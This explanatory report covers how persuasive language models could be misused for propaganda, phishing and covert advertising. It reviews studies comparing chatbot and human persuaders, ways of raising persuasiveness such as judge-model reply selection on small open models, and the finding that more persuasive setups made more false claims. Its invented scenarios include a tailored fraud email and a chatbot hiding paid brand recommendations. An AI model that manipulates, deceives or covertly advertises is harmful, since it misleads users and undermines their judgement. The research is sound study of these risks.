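# How persuasive language models could be misused for disinformation, phishing and advertising

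## What could persuasive language models be misused for, and how is their effect measured?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. Because these models write fluently, people can use them to persuade others, for honest or dishonest ends. Propagandists could use them to write disinformation, fraudsters to write phishing messages, and advertisers to write misleading ads.

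Language models have already been misused for propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped an Iranian campaign it nicknamed "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented Western journalists and planted articles under their names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles.

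In an invented example of fraud, the bookkeeper of a building firm gets an email that seems to come from the firm's roofing supplier. It names the site where the roofers worked that week, mentions an invoice that really is outstanding, and asks for payment to a new bank account, which belongs to a thief. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in scams and fraud as well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

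In the advertising example, which is also invented, a runner with a bad knee asks a chatbot which shoes to buy. The chatbot warmly recommends one brand and gives reasons, but doesn't disclose that the brand paid for the recommendation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, raise the possibility that if chatbots are funded by advertising, as search engines are, control over their biases could go to the highest bidder.

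### Where honest persuasion ends

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Some philosophers reserve the word for honest argument, but much research on AI follows the broader usage in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, evidence and sound reasons. Manipulation bypasses the target's judgement by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one kind of manipulation.

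*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) helps locate the limit of honest persuasion by saying that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. This suggests a rough test of whether a message would still work if the reader knew who sent it, why, and what it left out. The bookkeeper targeted by the fraud would not pay, but the runner who saw the advertisement might still buy the shoes if they are good, which is one reason advertising is harder to judge than fraud.

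The test fails in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing. This is why the definition also includes exploiting a weakness. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body works more on feeling than on reasoning, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Philosophers have no agreed definition that sorts all such cases correctly.

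True statements can also be manipulative if they are selected to mislead. Most real attempts mix honest argument with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Even a wholly honest argument can lead to harm. For example, an argument for a nutritious meal may persuade someone to feed it to a child with an allergy that nobody knew about. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish two harms. Process harm is the damage that manipulation always does to a person's reasoning. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

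Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its author's intent. Disinformation is content that someone spreads in order to deceive. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to sway a public, often by a state or its contractors, and it need not contain any falsehoods. OpenAI's October announcement also covered a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and concealed who was behind it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people who apparently had no idea whom they worked for, and that much of what it published seems to have been their own research, done in good faith.

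Phishing is sending messages that impersonate someone trusted in order to get a click, a password or money. One example is a text about a missed parcel sent to a million phones. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, such as an email written for a particular bookkeeper.

Manipulative advertising conceals that it is advertising or exploits a weakness of the buyer. People have long disputed how much ordinary advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that it very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Whether a practice is manipulative is a separate question from whether it works.

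### What a language model changes

Using a language model may change a message's quality, its cost, how well it suits an individual reader, and the sender's ability to respond to replies. Evidence about one of these changes is of little use for judging the others. For example, a model's essay could prove no more persuasive than a human's in an experiment and still be a hundred times cheaper to produce.

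Quality often depends more on avoiding mistakes than on eloquence. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, describe how propagandists writing for a foreign public give themselves away with misused idioms or recurring grammatical errors. Investigators also look for identical text across many accounts. A Russian front site about Syria was exposed because its invented journalists had begun to plagiarise each other. A model that writes idiomatic English and varies its wording each time removes those clues.

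Cost is the easiest of the four to quantify. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) collected press reports about Russian propaganda firms, where workers reportedly earned roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. Those figures give an expected cost of about 44 cents for a short post written by a human. At 2023 prices, a model produced one for between 0.05 and 2.5 cents.

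Those figures assume that nobody checks the output. More realistically, a person reads the model's drafts and throws out the bad ones. Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and writes *L* posts, so that a post costs *w/L*. Suppose the same person reviews drafts *α* times as fast as they write posts, that a share *p* of the drafts is usable, and that a draft costs *c* to generate. A usable post then costs

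(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *p*

Since *c* is tiny, the model saves money roughly whenever *α* is greater than 1/*p*. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing and a draft costs one cent, a post costs about 39 cents when one draft in four is usable, slightly less than a human-written post, and about 20 cents when half are usable. Musser concludes that a model saves money even if only about a quarter of its output is usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

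Fit, or personalisation, means matching a message to what the sender knows about its recipient. Advertisers and political campaigns have long tailored a few versions of a text to different groups. Goldstein and colleagues note that human writers could not feasibly produce a separate article for every combination of age, place and opinion, but a model can produce one on demand. Jones and Bergen report mixed findings on whether this extra tailoring makes messages more persuasive.

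Language models differ most from older propaganda in their ability to hold a conversation. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to objections and ask questions before choosing its arguments. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long exchanges can influence people in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these conversations.

### Why a cheap, average message can matter as much as a brilliant one

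A message's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the share of them it persuades. For example, a text that persuades 2% of the 10,000 people it reaches wins over 200, while one that persuades only 1% wins over 1,000 if its sender can afford versions for enough audiences to reach 100,000 people.

In fraud, cost alone can decide whether an attack happens. Suppose one recipient in 2,000 falls for a tailored email and loses $1,000. If each email takes a dollar's worth of labour, the thief spends $2,000 to steal $1,000, so the attack isn't worth running. If each email costs one cent, the thief spends $20 and makes $980, even though the emails are no more persuasive.

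Some propaganda can work even with low-quality messages. Goldstein and colleagues describe operations that aim only to distract people from an unwelcome story by filling the discussion with other material. Other operations are meant to make an opinion look widespread, which takes many speakers but not especially skilled ones. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan therefore suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may lie more in scale, speed and coordination than in the individual message.

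One weakness of this argument is that Musser's figures cover only writing, not the fake accounts and the work of getting text in front of people, which may cost more than the writing for some operations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) builds on the observation that a message must reach a person before it can be accepted. Its estimate for persuading one voter, including the cost of exposure, is $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by conventional campaigning. That is a real saving, but much smaller than the saving on writing. Traditional methods were also much easier to scale up. Jones and Bergen also point out that if both sides of a dispute use the same tools, their effects may cancel out.

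### History: the worry from 2019 to 2023

Concern about misuse predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing among the feared uses, although the model still needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Academics in the field reacted mostly negatively. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that the secrecy served to generate publicity. OpenAI then published successively larger versions over nine months, a process known as staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found minimal evidence of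 misuse in that time. People on forums discussed spam and phishing, but nobody seemed to be writing the code. They warned, however, that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. In a January 2023 report that grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts on AI and disinformation, Goldstein and colleagues judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but left open how they would be used.

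### How researchers measure the effect

Most measurements of persuasion compare people who received a message with a control group who did not. Suppose a study of a proposed tram line randomly assigns 1,000 people to read an article in favour of it and another 1,000 to read about gardening. Afterwards, 56% of the first group and 52% of the second support the tram, so the effect is 4 percentage points. Surveying only the article's readers, before and after, would not isolate the article's effect, because other news that week might also have changed their views.

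The measured effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on what the control group gets instead. Akbulut and colleagues had some participants discuss a topic with a chatbot that argued for one side, while the control group read information cards that also leaned to one side. This comparison measures how much more persuasive the chatbot is than one-sided text. If the control group had read about an unrelated topic such as gardening, the comparison would have measured the chatbot's total effect, which would probably be larger.

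Percentage points can mean two things. In the tram example, they are the difference between two shares of people. In many studies, participants instead rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and researchers report how far the average moved. An average shift of 3 points may mean that everyone moved by 3, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest did not change.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. With bell-shaped data, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If opinions on the tram have a standard deviation of 25 points, a message that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the sample to a position above about 58% of it. On a topic where people largely agree,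 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same 5-point shift would be an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

For phishing the standard measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a message. Here the wording of a result can mislead badly. Suppose a plain email gets 3 clicks per 100 recipients and a tailored one gets 9. The tailored email "triples the click rate", a relative increase of 200%. It also "adds six percentage points", the absolute increase. Both statements are correct and describe the same result. Neither is enough without the starting rate:

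| Click rate, plain to tailored | Relative increase | Absolute increase | Extra clicks per 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 9% | 200% (triples) | 6 percentage points | 600 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 200% (triples) | 0.2 percentage points | 20 |
| 30% to 36% | 20% | 6 percentage points | 600 |

Chance affects all such figures, especially in small samples. If 1,000 people received each email, the 3% and 9% above imply a true difference of roughly 4 to 8 percentage points, using the conventional 95% interval. With 100 people per email, the interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 12 points, so the tailoring might have had no effect.

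Someone who clicks a phishing link has already done part of what the attacker wants. A click on propaganda is much weaker evidence that it worked, because people click on and share things without changing their opinions. Goldstein and colleagues therefore call clicks and shares inadequate measures of social influence.

The measured effect of a message also depends on whether the average includes people it never reaches. Suppose a campaign picks 10,000 voters at random and sends each a link to its chatbot. Only 1,000 open it, and the conversation moves them by 4 points on average. Across all 10,000, the shift is 0.4 points. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who never received it. Researchers use it because voters who open the link differ from those who ignore it, perhaps because they are more curious or already half convinced,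 and comparing the two groups would attribute that difference to the chatbot. The two averages are nearly equal in a survey that pays people to read to the end, but they can differ tenfold when the message arrives in an ordinary inbox, as in this example.

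## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them so?

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's political opinions more than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were more persuasive than tournament winners, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In December 2025, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) had found no overall difference between models and people. Both results are probably right, because they concern different models and kinds of contest.

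### Contests between AI and human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on opinions, with 4,055 paid participants and about 16,000 conversations. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then spent a median of 14 minutes exchanging messages with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI partners were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

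The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. A baseline group of 132 people came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters voted to choose the proposals that everyone would argue about. In each of these stronger groups, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was £15 if they matched the AI and averaged £8.50 for the debaters.

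| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
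| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 paid hours in total, about 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, which is the sum of a group's effect and the AI's lead over that group. The debaters' effect was roughly two thirds as large.

After the first contest, 43 debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. A training tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points in the table compares the coached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Measured the same way, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching.

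Averages could hide a few people who beat the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of 275 individual persuaders. The best, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The set-up may have favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. The persuaders were also all strangers to the participants, so a friend or a family doctor might still out-persuade the AI. A face-to-face conversation might go differently as well. Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do, although *Artificial intelligence can persuade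 people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots also got people to sign real petitions. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised more for charity than canvassers did.

### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI answered in under a second, with 294 words on average. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words.

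The restricted AI had no measurable lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one, even though both kept participants talking for about the same number of turns. Message for message, the AI was about as good as a well-prepared champion debater, and it won when unrestricted because it could fit far more into each turn.

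Much of the extra text consisted of fact-checkable claims, which are statements that can be checked, whether true or false, such as "The scheme cost £40 million last year", rather than opinions such as "the scheme is a disgrace". The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 is associated with the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any advantage from being an AI.

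Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their sense that it understood them fell by only 7 points.

The count of claims is weaker evidence than the speed test because the number of claims was not randomly assigned. Persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways, such as knowing the subject better. The restriction also changed message length, waiting time and the number of claims together, so it cannot separate their effects.

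The number of claims probably explains a large part of persuasiveness, but not all of it. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were, so the debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average. Claims don't need to be true to work, since the number of accurate claims predicted the effects less well than the total number did.

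### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The risk of misuse depends partly on which changes make a model more persuasive and who can afford them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, post-training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. Some of the issues came from opinion polls, and the rest came from a list that GPT-4o drafted when asked for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning positions.

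Size here means the amount of computation that went into training the model. The largest models had used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Across all of them, the effect rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computation *C*:

effect ≈ constant + 1.6 × log₁₀(*C*)

Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. If this trend held, a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest models of early 2025 would gain only 3.2 points on a base of 10.6.

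The line also fits some models better than others. It fit well among open models, which anyone can download and modify, when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose makers each use their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were the same size. That gap came from post-training, and it was larger than the gain the line predicts from 100 times the computation.

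OpenAI has not published how it trained either version, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods of their own for making models more persuasive. One was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. This added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a second model as a judge. The researchers trained the judge on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the judge scored highest. This raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. A small version of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small open models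 can often run on a laptop, where the safeguards a company builds into its own service don't apply. A would-be propagandist would have more trouble getting tens of thousands of measured conversations to train a judge.

For commercial models, the judge added only 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that these models write more uniform replies, so the judge has less variety to choose from.

Instructions take even less effort, since anyone can type them. Each chatbot in the experiment received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible and produced an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, more than any other. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values,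 and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Both may still work well for human campaigners speaking to people face to face, since the experiment tested only chatbots' attempts at them.

Across the eight instructions, too, persuasion rose with the number of claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim per conversation. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

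Conversations were also more persuasive than single messages. Participants who read a 200-word message instead of chatting moved by 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 if GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A message thus had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, which matters for propaganda because sending someone a message is much easier than getting them to talk for nine minutes.

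Someone trying to persuade people would combine all these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination in their data moves people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures are 26.1 and 15.2. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

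People may hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on housing policy. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the models had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts.

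Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots moved opposing voters much further in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Two months before the 2024 American election, among more than 2,300 participants, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

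Familiarity with the candidates may explain much of this gap. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics changed their views the most, and that the largest shift came in a further test with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. If new facts are more persuasive to people who know little about a subject, chatbots threaten obscure referendums and local contests more than presidential elections.

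Even 3.9 points is a large effect in campaigning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Waldron reports that the shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. However, that comparison spans different years and samples, and it is easier for a chatbot to persuade someone who is paid to talk to it than for an advertisement to persuade someone watching television.

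A fairer comparison tests chatbots and campaign videos on the same participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and videos of 30 to 60 seconds, and found no sign that the chatbot was more persuasive. Three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, got a different result when they repeated the comparison with newer models. Their 2026 paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people.

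In August 2025 the researchers asked whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge residents. A campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The video on a second issue, the minimum wage, failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study. After adjustment for differences between the samples, the increases were 5.9 percentage points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures measure the increase in the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, so they aren't comparable with the 13 points in the contest with debaters, which measure an average movement along a scale.

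In November 2025 Chen and colleagues compared four newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The ranking is only approximate. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, two models must differ by about 4 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Claude led Grok by 6 points on that issue, but led GPT-5 by only 2. The comparison also covered only two issues, both American, which is a narrow base for ranking models in general.

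The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether facts make models more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots the instruction that had worked best in the levers experiment. Compared with a plain instruction, it increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points) and Grok 4 (from 10.4 to 13.7), but nearly halved that of GPT-5 (from 20.4 to 11.0). On average across all models, it made no difference.

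In one study, a second model rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no connection with how much people's views changed. Urging people to act, for instance by calling a representative, had the strongest connection. But the change in views may have come first, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has already started to agree.

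Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots became much less persuasive when they could not use facts. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may simply make a model worse at conversation. That objection does not apply to the speed test with the debaters, where the restricted AI could still use any facts. The experiments suggest that a model has an advantage if it can deliver many relevant claims, but that telling it to do so can backfire. Recent models already write a lot (the median conversation in November 2025 contained 757 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant), and the instruction may have led GPT-5 to replace something that worked better with more statistics.

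### Does it help to tailor the argument to the individual?

Fears about personalised political messages grew after 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claims that it had targeted voters individually. Language models make such tailoring cheap, but tailored messages are not necessarily more persuasive.

Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and the gain is limited by how much their responses differ. Suppose one argument for the tram line from the previous section is about clean air and another is about jobs, and each moves the average person by 6 points. If each argument moves everyone by exactly 6 points, knowing who the reader is doesn't help. But if the clean-air argument moves parents by 8 points and everyone else by 4, and the jobs argument does the reverse, then sending each group the more effective argument moves people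 by 8 points instead of 6.

Personalisation added little in the levers experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest gave the chatbot the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. The other two trained the chatbot, or a second model used to select its replies, on this information and details like age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

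Several earlier studies with older models had also found little benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored had no significant advantage on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

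Other studies found more benefit from tailoring messages to the recipient. Tappin and colleagues (2023) used ready-made messages instead of a language model. They tested which messages persuaded which kinds of people and then assigned them accordingly. This was clearly more persuasive than showing everyone the same message, but mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain. Simchon and colleagues (2024), who used models from the GPT-3 generation, found that political advertisements matched to the reader's personality were more persuasive than unmatched ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 debated more persuasively than humans when it had personal data about its opponent, but not reliably so without the data.

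Sample size explains part of the disagreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, a study needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16*σ*² / *d*²

people in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. If *σ* is 20 points, detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes about 35,000 people per group. The debates with GPT-4 had 300 participants for each comparison between AI and human. Split evenly, a group of that size gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. A study that small will usually miss an effect of half a point, and when it does find something significant, the estimate is likely to be too large.

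The studies also differed in what they compared tailored messages with. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with human opponents. GPT-4 clearly outperformed them when it had personal data, but its lead was unclear without it. This does not establish that the data made the difference, because the two leads may differ only by chance.

The choice of comparison also matters for single messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote messages in the style of a Democrat or a Republican for 4,955 Americans. For the claim that American elections are rigged, a message in the style of the reader's own party was 4.3 points more persuasive than one in the style of the other party. Compared with a neutral message, the advantage was only 2.6 points and was not significant after correction for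 the number of tests. Across all the issues, matching the reader's party made no significant difference. The comparison with the neutral message is the useful one because a real campaign would be unlikely to send the mismatched version.

Another possible reason is that personal data adds little to what people volunteer within a minute or two of conversation. A chatbot with no profile of a person can still pick up their views from the first reply and respond to them.

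The findings from GPT-3 and GPT-4 are dated, and the levers experiment used no model later than spring 2025, so newer models might make better use of personal data. On present evidence, though, a propagandist gains more from a better model or a better instruction than from a stolen voter database. This holds only for political argument. In spear phishing, a personal detail has the different task of making the sender look genuine.

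### Why did a meta-analysis find no difference?

The older literature gives a more modest picture of AI persuasion. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 experiments on all kinds of AI communicators, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, and found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall. Those experiments provide almost no evidence about current chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only studies that compared language models directly with people. It drew 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants.

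They expressed each estimate as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI group and the human group in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in favour of the AI, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the tram example, this average is half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of humans to about 2 in favour of AI. With the same standard deviation, the AI's 8.2-point lead over random laypeople in 2026 would be a *g* of about 0.33.

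Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, even with only seven studies. The interval is narrow, and the studies disagree with one another. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation between estimates to real differences and the rest to sampling error. An average of zero can therefore hide some settings where the AI does better and others where it does worse. They tried to identify these settings, but 12 estimates were too few to reveal much. No single factor was significant on its own. With all factors in one model, conversations came out far ahead of single messages, but GPT-3 also came out ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be fitting noise.

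Weak human opponents cannot explain the tie either, because they would tilt the comparison in the AI's favor. Opponents' skill does help explain why the size of the AI's lead varies. In the 2026 contests, the lead fell from 8.2 points over random laypeople to 4.6 over elite debaters. A claim that a model "beats humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the humans were.

The age of the models explains more. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4 and three from Claude 3.5 or 3.7. The closest thing to a direct test is the pair of advertising studies, which much the same team ran with a similar design. They found a tie for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a clear win for the models of August 2025.

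Still, older models could be persuasive. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that messages from early models shifted opinions even on polarised topics such as an assault weapons ban. In the study with 4,955 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants. GPT-4's plain messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average, though mainly when they argued for right-leaning positions.

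The format of the contest probably matters as much as the model. Seven of the 12 estimates in Hölbling and colleagues' analysis compare single messages. A person who writes one message in advance can take an hour, look up the figures and write as much as the model, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage. Researchers removed the same advantage when they slowed the AI down against the coached debaters, and that result was also a tie. In live conversation, however, the model can produce five times as many words per reply without making anyone wait. Campaign videos are at a similar disadvantage, since a speaker says only 75 to 150 words in 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots of August 2025 wrote a median of 614.

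If this explanation is right, how much a propagandist gains from a model's persuasiveness depends on the type of operation. An operation that posts articles or short comments mainly saves money, because the model's text is about as good as a professional's. One that can draw people into long text conversations gains a level of persuasiveness that even expert humans have not matched.

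## Can a language model talk people into false beliefs?

Language models can talk people into false beliefs, at least for a short time. When researchers instructed chatbots to argue for conspiracy theories, people's belief in the theories rose about as much as it fell when the chatbots argued against them. The contests with debaters and canvassers could not have shown this because they concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree, so someone who changed their mind hadn't necessarily made a mistake. To test whether a model can mislead people, researchers need questions with right answers, or at least a way to check the model's claims.

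### Early tests with propaganda articles

The first experiments used articles instead of conversations. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same points, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among Americans who read no article, 24% agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or threw out the weakest articles, GPT-3's propaganda could be as persuasive as the originals.

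GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this result is best read as a minimum for what models can do. The experiment also didn't include accurate articles for comparison, so it could not show whether it is harder to persuade people of a falsehood than of the truth.

### Methods that raise persuasion lower accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that chatbots made in the levers experiment. They used a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate:

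| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (average for all models) | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | 12.5 percentage points lower |
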